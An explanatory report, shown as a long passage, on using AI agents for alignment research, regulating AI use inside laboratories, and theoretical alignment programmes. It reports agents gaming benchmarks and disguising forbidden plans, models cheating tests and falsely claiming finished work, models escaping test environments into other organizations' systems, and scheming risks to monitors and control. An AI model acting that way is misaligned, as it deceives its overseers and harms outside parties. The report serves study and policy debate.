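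### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues set a broader task in August 2026. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and power seeking, in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

For each benchmark, the researchers measured what fraction of the gap the method closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. They combined the results from several benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the values and takes a root. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average is 33% but its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not do well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

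For all ten failures, the leading methods improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements also held when researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. Agents that had only one benchmark to improve did not find methods that worked more widely, so the variety of benchmarks seems to matter.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. But the people had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues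 do not treat the result as a direct comparison between people and agents. They also found that agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own, so human guidance may add little on problems of this kind.

The methods may have reduced the models' capabilities in ways that the experiment could not reliably detect. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed the capability check because the samples were too small to reliably detect a drop of that size.

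A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had retrained the same model, hoping for a better score. Other agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan in their method descriptions. The only flagged method to reach the top three for any failure was a lucky rerun. The true number of cheating methods may be higher, because the monitor was itself Claude Opus 4.8 and could share the agents' blind spots. The agents were also not trying hard to avoid detection.

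A smaller experiment was closer to the third step of the plan. Claude Sonnet 5 helped align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised Opus's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet could only create training data, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning.

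Both experiments show that agents can cheaply improve scores on a metric that people have chosen. Most of the remaining difficulty is in choosing the metric and deciding what a good score means, which is close to what Leike expected in 2023. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Models still make many errors in complex research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites convincing but false mathematical proofs and exaggerated reports of incomplete work. Such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Transformer also reports a study in which language models tended to rate their actions as safer and more correct than they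 were, which is a bad sign for plans to have AI review research done by AI.

### How honest agents could produce false reassurance

Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI argue that, under this plan, agents could help produce a persuasive but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them is scheming. The assessment is an estimate of the chance that the next model is scheming, and researchers would use it to decide whether to deploy that model.

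Nobody can safely measure what the assessment is about. Researchers cannot give a model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models with planted flaws. Someone then has to judge how much each result reveals about the real system. This is a hard-to-supervise task, and human researchers get it wrong too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in AI-written research would be harder to find:

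- Training favours errors that reviewers miss, as in Wentworth's explanation of slop.
- Agents make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. An agent might name a file in a way that reveals to the model that it is in a test for scheming.
- Agents can produce far more research than people have time to check.
- The arguments may eventually become too difficult for any human to follow.

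Other sciences recover from such errors because later experiments expose them. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, and they abandoned the idea after experiments contradicted it and a better theory replaced it. In alignment, deploying a misaligned model might be what exposes the error.

Even if every paper is correct, people can combine their results incorrectly. Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and agents then write ten papers with reassuring results. Each result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, each one halves the odds of scheming, so together they reduce the odds from 1:4 to 1:4,096.

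Now suppose all ten papers assume that a model's character in tests is the same as its character elsewhere, and that this assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model would get reassuring results as often as an aligned one. Given that 10% chance, the ten results are only about ten times as likely for an aligned model as for a scheming one, instead of 1,024 times.

| Evidence | Chance that the model is scheming |
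|---|---|
| No papers | 20% |
| Ten independent papers | 0.02% |
| Ten papers that share the doubtful assumption | 2.5% |
| A hundred papers that share it | 2.4% |
| Ten papers that share it, and one that does not need it | 1.2% |

Treating the ten papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 100. Ninety more papers of the same kind would barely reduce the risk, but a single paper that does not rely on the assumption would halve it. Research by AI is especially likely to have this problem, since the agents may all be copies of one model. The problem would also recur with each new model. If ten successive models each carried an independent 2.5% risk, the chance of at least one failure would be about 22%.

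In practice, the shared assumption may be one that nobody has noticed, so Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods of supervision are enough. In debate, for instance, AI systems break a claim into parts that a person can judge, but debate does not show how to combine those judgements when the parts are uncertain and related. One of their suggestions is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could examine closely. Researchers could score these studies by how well another agent can predict the original findings from them.

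The argument describes ways automated alignment research could fail but does not establish how likely they are. Human alignment researchers also share assumptions, and agents could check far more of those assumptions than people have time to. Carlsmith would add that experiments on how to supervise AI are among the easier kinds of research to automate. But someone has to judge whether those experiments apply to real alignment research, and Bowkis and colleagues think people get this kind of judgement wrong.

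### When to hand over

An alignment MVP does not have to take charge. Carlsmith thinks people could keep evaluating its work and step in when they find a problem. Greenblatt expects this to become too slow as AI improves, so he asks what would have to be true before people could defer to AI on nearly everything, including strategy. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* gives his conditions:

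- The AIs are not scheming, and nothing else makes tests of their behaviour badly misleading, such as someone tampering with their training data.
- They try to do a good job on open-ended work that nobody can check.
- They are about as good as top human experts at safety research, and have similarly good judgement where feedback is poor.
- They stay this way while doing work that would take people years or decades.
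- The developer still has enough lead over its competitors for the AIs to make their successors safe.

The AIs do not have to be perfect, because they can improve their own alignment and judgement as they go. Greenblatt hopes that an AI above some threshold would reliably make its successors better, while one below it would let errors build up. He is fairly confident that such a threshold exists, but says nobody really knows where it is.

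He would hand over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable AIs are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. AIs at the level of top experts might already work more than 30 times as fast as people. If the initial handoff goes well, which is the hardest part, he thinks the AIs would probably have more than a 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead. If there were only a 40% chance of meeting his other conditions, the overall chance of success this way would be about 36%.

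Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen turned these ideas into a rough alignment roadmap to accompany *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026). The roadmap is for a world in which a responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months. In the main scenario of *AI 2040*, by contrast, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

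The company prepares until AI roughly triples the labour available for AI research. It then concentrates on keeping its AIs under control, checking them for scheming, and getting better safety research out of them. When its AIs have the general abilities needed for a handoff, it stops making them more capable. It uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy, then hands over to them, leaving the rest of the lead for their work.

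Three kinds of test guide the work. Researchers test whether safeguards would hold against an AI that tried to get around them, study models that resemble schemers in some important way, and measure how well models do safety research, including hard conceptual work. If one kind of test fails and researchers notice, they can switch to methods they have strong independent reasons to trust. The roadmap has no good solution for a test that fails unnoticed. Greenblatt and Larsen say a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome.

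The roadmap also includes estimates of how far safety research might fall behind. In one, Greenblatt calculates the speed-up in safety research by raising the speed-up in AI research to the power of 0.6. If AI research becomes three times as fast, safety research becomes 1.9 times as fast. If AI research becomes 15 times as fast, safety research becomes only 5.1 times as fast, and researchers would get about a third as much safety work done for each step in capability as they do now. Safety research could do better than this if computing power limits capabilities research more than it limits safety research.

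### Will companies use their AI for safety?

The researcher Michael Dickens doubts that companies would carry out the plan even if it could work. AI companies already employ many human researchers and assign a small percentage of them to alignment, and he expects them to divide human-level AIs in much the same way. He also expects the leading company to have a competitor a few months behind and to say that it cannot risk stopping. It may keep saying so until its AI is too powerful to control.

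A company could answer that its priorities will change when its systems become dangerous. In *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman, who manages safety work at Anthropic, calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" in the early period, subject to potentially very demanding safety constraints. His reason is that safety researchers need access to the best models. Dickens has some sympathy for this, but thinks a company that intends to put safety first later should show it by doing so now.

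One commenter replied that the share might not need to change. If a company always spends 5% of its resources on alignment, that 5% will pay for a more powerful workforce as the problem becomes harder. This could be enough if AI speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally. But if AI speeds up capabilities research by a factor of 15 and alignment research by a factor of 5.1, and progress is proportional to resources, the company would have to raise the share to about 13% just to keep the present balance, which may already give alignment too little.

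OpenAI's record supports Dickens. When it announced the Superalignment team, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received it. The promise also did not cover computing power that OpenAI acquired later, so if the company's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total.

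AI companies have commercial reasons to do some of this work. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that a business buying AI for all its staff needs the AI to tell them the truth, even when they don't want to hear it. This demand should help reduce flattery and careless errors that customers notice, but it gives AI companies much less reason to pay for research on failures that would first appear in superintelligence.

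### What to prepare now

The most urgent thing to measure is how often people miss errors in AI-written alignment research. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving safety researchers faulty work, without telling them which parts are faulty, and seeing what they catch. Its author now thinks this design mostly doesn't work as it stands, but something similar might. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts supervise AI on tasks that experts can mark afterwards. They also suggest that one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, looks for them. The samples need to be large, because reviewers who catch all of 30 planted errors could still be missing up to about 10% of errors of that kind.

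Someone also has to build benchmarks for automated alignment research. Researchers told Transformer that they knew of no public benchmark that tests whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and that the field has not agreed on what would be good enough. A useful benchmark would check whether a model admits uncertainty and refuses to cut corners when nobody is likely to review its work. It should include conceptual work as well as experiments.

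Good test material is limited because a result already in a model's training data can't be used to test whether the model could have found it on its own. The roadmap suggests asking models to rediscover unpublished work by theoretical groups, including MIRI. Funders could pay researchers to keep some finished results private, along with the notes, failed attempts and discussions that led to them, since these records are hard to reconstruct later. The need for such material also gives people who expect AI to take over most theoretical work a reason to fund some of it now.

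Companies should commit computing power to safety research in more precise terms than OpenAI did. A company could reserve a percentage of its current total each quarter, count what its AI agents use as well as what experiments use, and let an outside auditor publish the amount used. The commitment should specify who can use the computing power and what counts as safety research, or the company could relabel ordinary product work. Outside groups can do a good deal without such a commitment, since the experiment by Wen and colleagues cost about as much as a few months of a researcher's salary. But they cannot easily test whether a method works on a company's largest models.

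Stopping rules are easier to agree on before a company has a model that it wants to release. A developer could adopt rules such as these:

- If reviewers miss more than an agreed share of planted errors, AI-written research does not count towards the safety assessment.
- If the assessment would exceed the risk limit without one shared assumption, the developer waits for evidence that does not need the assumption.
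- If research agents turn out to be scheming, the developer stops using them to judge their successors and rechecks their earlier work.
- If a model has the abilities needed for a handoff but has not passed the tests, the developer does not train a more capable one.

In the ten-paper example, a developer with a risk limit of 1% would deploy the model if it treated the papers as independent. Under the second rule, the developer would wait, because if the papers' assumption is false, they provide no evidence and the risk goes back to 20%.

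Greenblatt expects companies to mistakenly keep increasing capability while putting off preparations for a handoff, because handing over sounds more frightening. They may never decide to hand over, and people will just become too slow to follow what the AIs are doing. A rule that delays only the formal handoff would not prevent this, so it also has to stop companies from training more capable models.

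## Setting policy for AI systems that do AI research

Most product safety rules apply when a company releases a product to the public. That is too late if most of the danger comes around early transformative AI, because a laboratory can use a new model for its own research long before releasing it. During that time, a scheming model could sabotage safety work, plant flaws in its successor or copy itself to computers outside the company. The mistake in Wentworth's central scenario, trusting an AI's bad alignment research, also happens inside a laboratory.

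Companies have already had accidents while testing models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments. A safety check before public release cannot prevent an accident that happens during testing.

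### How much AI speeds up AI research

Rules on internal use are more urgent if AI already speeds up AI research, because each model then helps build the next one sooner. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had extensive access to the company. According to a summary by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

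Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might speed up other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own work, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. But according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement,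 in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains.

Both statements could be true. AI might do a lot of the work that keeps progress on trend when it would otherwise slow down, or the situation might have changed between the two statements. If they conflict, the index is better evidence than a remark in an interview.

AI is better at some parts of research than others. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Epoch AI asked models to discover a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the models' best efforts achieved 15% of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. AI that codes well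 may therefore speed up a laboratory's work long before AI can replace its researchers, so a rule that applies only once AI can replace them would come late.

### Six ways to regulate work inside laboratories

| Instrument | What triggers it | Who checks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold for automated AI research | Test results or the pace of research reach a set level | Usually the company | The tests miss the ability, or the level is too high |
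| Evaluation before internal use | A company wants to use a new model for its own work | The company's safety team, sometimes with outside testers | The model does harm during training or testing |
| Incident reporting | Someone notices that a model has caused or nearly caused harm | A government office | Nobody notices, or the legal definition leaves the incident out |
| Outside audit | A set date or a major change at the company | An independent organization | The company withholds evidence or ignores the findings |
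| Disclosure of how the company uses computing power | The end of a reporting period | An auditor with access to the company's records | Staff mislabel research or run it on hidden chips |
| Security of model weights | The company has a model that would be dangerous if stolen | Security experts who try to steal it | The real thief is more skilled, or is an insider or the model itself |

In their safety frameworks, companies set capability thresholds and promise to add safeguards or stop when a model reaches one. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, one test for the highest level of self-improvement was a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company that waits three months to confirm such a speed-up will have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. The twofold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic is far below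 this level, but it could still matter a great deal for safety.

Tests of the models could give an earlier warning, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues caution that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the policy framework OpenAI offered to lawmakers was far more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure capabilities, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessments.

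A rule requiring evaluation before internal use has to define which version of a model counts as new, because companies train models continuously and use intermediate versions to test and improve later ones. It also has to cover research agents that start using a model without a staff member deciding they should.

Outside auditors can find weaknesses that a company has missed or played down. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. The risk may still have been low. METR could publish its criticism, but it had no power to make Anthropic change its plans.

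Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Good security makes it harder for people to steal the weights and for a scheming model to escape, but it doesn't stop a company from trusting a dangerous model that stays on the company's own servers.

### What the rules covered in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. The Next Web reported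 in October that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the tests in which AI agents escaped and attacked other systems.

The Commission may soon have to take a position. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over such incidents as early as that month. If the exemption covers these incidents, the EU's powers will mostly not apply during the period that people with an early-risk view worry about.

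California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds, secure unreleased model weights and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of internal-use risk every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

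The law lets companies choose their own thresholds, so it can punish a company for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one. Its definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, so a company might not have to report an agent that broke into another firm's computers without hurting anyone. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, whereas the EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million.

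The US government's framework for early access to advanced AI models is voluntary. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) says that companies can have the government test a model as early as 30 days before launch, and that the threshold for inclusion is classified. Companies may still feel pressure to take part. Lawfare (October 2026) describes the framework as a de facto licensing system in practice, partly because the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. But the testing window is tied to the launch date, so a company can use a model internally for as long as it likes before the window opens.

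The White House accord of September 2026 reaches further into laboratories. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment. They also agreed to have an internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee oversee this monitoring. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they have since accepted:

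- By 31 December 2026, each company will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a meeting of the board committee.

These commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The accord creates no new legal duties, and Mascellino reports that President Trump said AI firms should police themselves. Each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

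A draft federal bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would address part of this problem. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license auditors, and would require frontier developers to hire one to audit them regularly. The centre would get $100 million a year. Licensing could keep out incompetent auditors, but companies could still choose the most lenient licensed auditor.

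### Slowing development within the United States

None of these rules limits how fast a company can automate its research. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They called this "pacing the frontier." IFP objects that the term is vague enough to cover many different policies, but agrees that the government should start some preparation.

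A week after the employees' statement, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four tentative options:

1. A temporary pause. The government could require companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers with existing models.
2. Minimum shares of computing power. Companies might have to use 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities.
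3. An age limit on research models. Companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do AI research.
4. A risk ceiling. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for the coming period, and the government would set a maximum.

The Project would start with the pause if dangerous capabilities were close, then move to either minimum shares or the age limit, and work towards the risk ceiling. Under the minimum shares, companies would have to publish their safety research results and most of the code. Auditors would then not need to decide whether the research was really about safety, because a company that used the computing power reserved for safety to improve capabilities would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

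The age limit has its largest effect if AI greatly accelerates AI research, so people who doubt that it will should expect the limit to have few drawbacks. The limit would also delay when a model could sabotage research or align its successor to itself. But auditors would have to recognize when an AI is helping with AI research, which is difficult if the same agents also write ordinary software.

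A risk ceiling directly targets what people care about most, and it would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design. The Project's example allows an average risk of about 1% per month at each of three companies. Over an 18-month transition, that is about a 42% chance of AI takeover, compared with the 75% the Project assumes at full speed. But a monthly ceiling permits more total risk the longer the transition lasts. If slower development stretched the transition to 30 months, the same ceiling would permit a total of about 60%. A regulator would have to limit the total as well, or lower the monthly figure as the transition grew longer.

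These options also slow different stages. The AI Futures Project expects a constant limit on research computing to add most of its extra time at relatively low levels of capability, though the Project thinks time is more valuable later, when AI can do more useful safety work. The age limit slows the later stages more. Someone who expects the most risk from the first scheming systems could reasonably prefer the minimum shares, while someone closer to Cotton-Barratt's view should prefer the age limit or a well-run risk ceiling.

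Gan questions whether capabilities research needs to slow. In his model, a regulator limits both the loss of services to customers and the delay to any advance. Under his baseline assumptions, a rule that takes computing power for safety only from customers, and takes most of it early, performs within one percentage point of the best rule he tested that also cuts capabilities research. Companies would probably resist such a rule because their income comes from customers. The result also depends on how productive safety research is, which has not been measured.

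The government may lack the power to do any of this soon. The AI Futures Project thinks officials could require pacing with little preparation, but a reader of its blog replied that no existing statute mentions the allocation of computing power, frontier training runs or limits on capability. The Project accepts that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress.

The other common objection is that China would overtake the United States. The Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the more important advantage is computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much. Both arguments depend on security, because going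 faster does not preserve a lead for long if China can steal the best American models.

### Verifying how companies use their computing power

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a smaller first step: companies would regularly report how they divide their computing power, and outside auditors would verify the reports. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every form of pacing short of switching off the chips requires such verified reports. For example, a company could evade an age limit on models by running a newer one on chips that the auditors don't know about.

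Lifland also wants rules to slow improvements in software. If a rule only delayed training runs, these improvements would accumulate, and capabilities could jump when the government approved a run. Restricting the computing power available for experiments would help prevent this, but only if auditors could verify the restriction.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the procedure. A company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it and for how long. It converts different kinds of chip to a common unit, sorts the jobs by purpose and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An auditor then verifies them. These are the proposal's example figures for a company before and after it slows down:

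| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Improving capabilities | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Detecting misuse by customers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The hardest step is deciding what counts as improving capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. The simplest rule would be to count everything a company does, but then companies could not shift the computing power they free up to safety research. A broad definition also makes some safety research compete with capabilities research for the same limited share of computing power.

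Dean and Larsen propose that each company publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it has labelled as non-capabilities work, sampled at random in proportion to the computing power they use. If a tenth of the computing power labelled this way went to capabilities research, the sample would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45%. Someone reading the descriptions would still have to recognize that the project was capabilities research.

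They accept that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of the total, a company limited to 15% could use 21%. They suggest first putting the disclosures in companies' SB 53 frameworks, then moving them to a channel with heavier penalties for false statements, such as financial reports.

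Dean and Larsen estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. A percentage limit allows more research as the company's computing power grows. Cutting capabilities research from 66% to 15% reduces its computing power by a factor of 4.4, so it returns to its original level once the company's total has grown 4.4 times. A regulator who wanted the effect to last would have to lower the percentage or set an absolute limit.

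### Would such rules only make the race tidier?

Critics say rules like these would make a race to superintelligence more orderly but not safe. MIRI's technical governance team considers a future of private development with limited government intervention "extremely unsafe", and has not seen a credible account of how it could remain stable. In that future, companies would keep racing and the risk of losing control would stay high.

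This is a fair criticism of the US rules in force. A company could meet every deadline in the White House accord, send California its risk summaries and still build superintelligence as fast as it can. Weak rules could also do harm if companies used them to argue for overriding stronger ones.

Pacing would change the speed of the race, but its supporters do not think a year is enough. Dean and Larsen say a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable, such as an international slowdown. The criticism is therefore mainly about whether governments would use the year that way.

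The value of the rules also depends on whether they improve safety research or only prevent early accidents. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, rules that only halve the early risk add about 1.6 percentage points to the chance of surviving both stages. If they also raise from 30% to 40% the chance that early AI produces sound safety research and developers use it, the gain is 8.2 points. For someone who thinks that even sound research would leave only a 20% chance of surviving superintelligence, both improvements together add only about 1.6 points. People with MIRI's outlook therefore have little reason to value these rules for their direct effects.

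They have more reason to value verified disclosure, because a government that wants to stop AI development will also need to know where the chips are and what they are used for. The same auditors and logging systems could check compliance with a modest limit or a much stricter one. Disclosure is therefore a good investment for a funder who is unsure which stage is more dangerous, though the systems would need to be much harder to cheat before rival states could rely on them.

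One way to assess a proposed rule is to ask what a company would have to stop doing after a bad result. The accord specifies nothing. Under SB 53, the company has to follow whatever its own framework requires. The EU can keep a model off the European market, but the developer might still be free to use it for research. A risk ceiling with legal force could require the developer to stop using the model internally, which is what an early-risk view calls for.

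## Choosing theoretical research for superintelligence

People can learn a good deal about existing AI from rules and audits. But nobody can safely test a superintelligence, so researchers need some other reason to think that what they have learned will apply to one.

In other fields, engineers get such reasons from theory. Doubling every dimension of a bridge makes it eight times as heavy but gives its supports only four times the cross-section, so the stress from its own weight doubles. A design that passed every test at small scale could collapse at full size. An engineer who understands why can predict the collapse without building the large bridge.

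Theorists want similar knowledge about minds, partly because, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) points out, a highly intelligent system may not be fooled by tests that tempt it to misbehave. But a theorem holds only for systems that meet its assumptions, so a funder has to look for theory whose assumptions a superintelligence would probably meet.

### Five programmes

| Programme | Question | Result that would count as success |
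|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | What is an agent, and when does it keep its goals as it changes itself? | Conditions that any safe agent must meet, then a design that meets them |
| Natural abstractions | Do different minds form the same concepts? | A way to find the concepts inside an AI and aim it at the ones its users care about |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | What does it mean, mathematically, for two agents to be aligned? | Exact requirements for a training method that produces an aligned agent |
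| Formal explanations of models | How likely is a network to do something catastrophic? | Estimates at least as accurate as sampling for the same computing cost |
| Scientist AI | Can AI be useful for science without pursuing goals? | A capable predictor that can also vet other AIs' actions |

These programmes are tiny. Arb Research estimated that in 2025 the learning-theoretic agenda had the equivalent of three full-time staff, and that natural abstractions, formal explanations and Scientist AI each had between one and ten. A large grant could double the staff of any one of them if the right people were available.

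Wentworth leads the work on natural abstractions. The bias of a coin is a simple example. For someone who knows the bias, one batch of flips gives no further information about another. Someone who doesn't know it can work it out from either batch, if the batch is large enough. Wentworth and David Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent, and they have shown that, under certain conditions, two agents that make the same predictions must share such variables even if they think very differently. If human values depend on concepts like this, researchers might locate them inside an AI and replace whatever it is searching for with what its users want. The weak point is the assumption that both agents make the same predictions, since a superintelligence would predict much better than people do and might need concepts that people lack.

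The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy wants a theory of agents that covers both humans and AI. Standard Bayesian learning assumes that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, but a real agent is a small part of a world it cannot fully model. In Kosoy's alternative, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can leave parts of the world unspecified, and the agent plans for the worst case that fits the hypothesis. Researchers can then try to prove limits on how much the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. Such a limit would amount to an alignment guarantee if "best" meant best by human values, so the agenda also needs a mathematical account of what humans want.

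Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, hopes to avoid the problem of AI goals by building a system without any. His Scientist AI would model the world, report its uncertainty, check actions that other AIs propose, and perhaps later help people design safer agents. It might still acquire something like a goal. For instance, if people act on its forecasts, training could favour forecasts that come true because people believed them. Companies want agents, so to succeed, Scientist AI would probably have to work as a safeguard on agents as well as a replacement for them.

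### Estimating rare failures

Formal explanations are ARC's programme, which has the most measurable results of the five. *Competing with sampling* starts from a simple plan in which developers build a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, search for inputs that make catastrophe more likely, and train the model to make it less likely on those inputs. This requires measuring very small probabilities, and running the model on random inputs is a slow way to measure them.

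Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The overall probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so an estimate from random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ runs. An algorithm that uses the three-condition structure can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about three million runs. Real networks have far more complicated structure, and ARC expects a full explanation of one to be as large and unreadable as the network itself, so only an algorithm would read it. ARC hopes that finding the explanation would take no more compute than training the network, which would roughly double the total compute needed.

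Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this for simple networks with random weights. For a network n units wide, reaching an average error of about ε by sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², provided the required error is small enough. It works out the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of the signals layer by layer, without running any examples through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer, which is encouraging for work on catastrophes.

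However, a random network has learned nothing, and the method becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order of statistic the method tracks. With K = 3, doubling the depth would raise that limit eightfold. ARC plans to extend the method to trained networks one training step at a time, and says that even its work on random networks is incomplete. Even a perfect estimator would not stop a model cleverer than the detector from producing a catastrophic output that the detector accepts, and ARC has a separate plan for that problem.

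### The Löbian obstacle

The potential results of agent foundations are harder to see, so it helps to follow one problem from start to finish. Suppose an AI runs a power station and takes an action only if it can prove, in a fixed proof system T, that the action is safe. It considers handing control to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T.

The AI cannot list everything its successor will do, because an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart. MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls this the Vingean principle. The AI therefore has to reason about its successor's actions in general terms. Let φ be the statement "opening valve 7 is safe".

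1. The successor will open valve 7 only if T proves φ.
2. If T proves φ, then φ is true.
3. So if the successor opens valve 7, doing so is safe.

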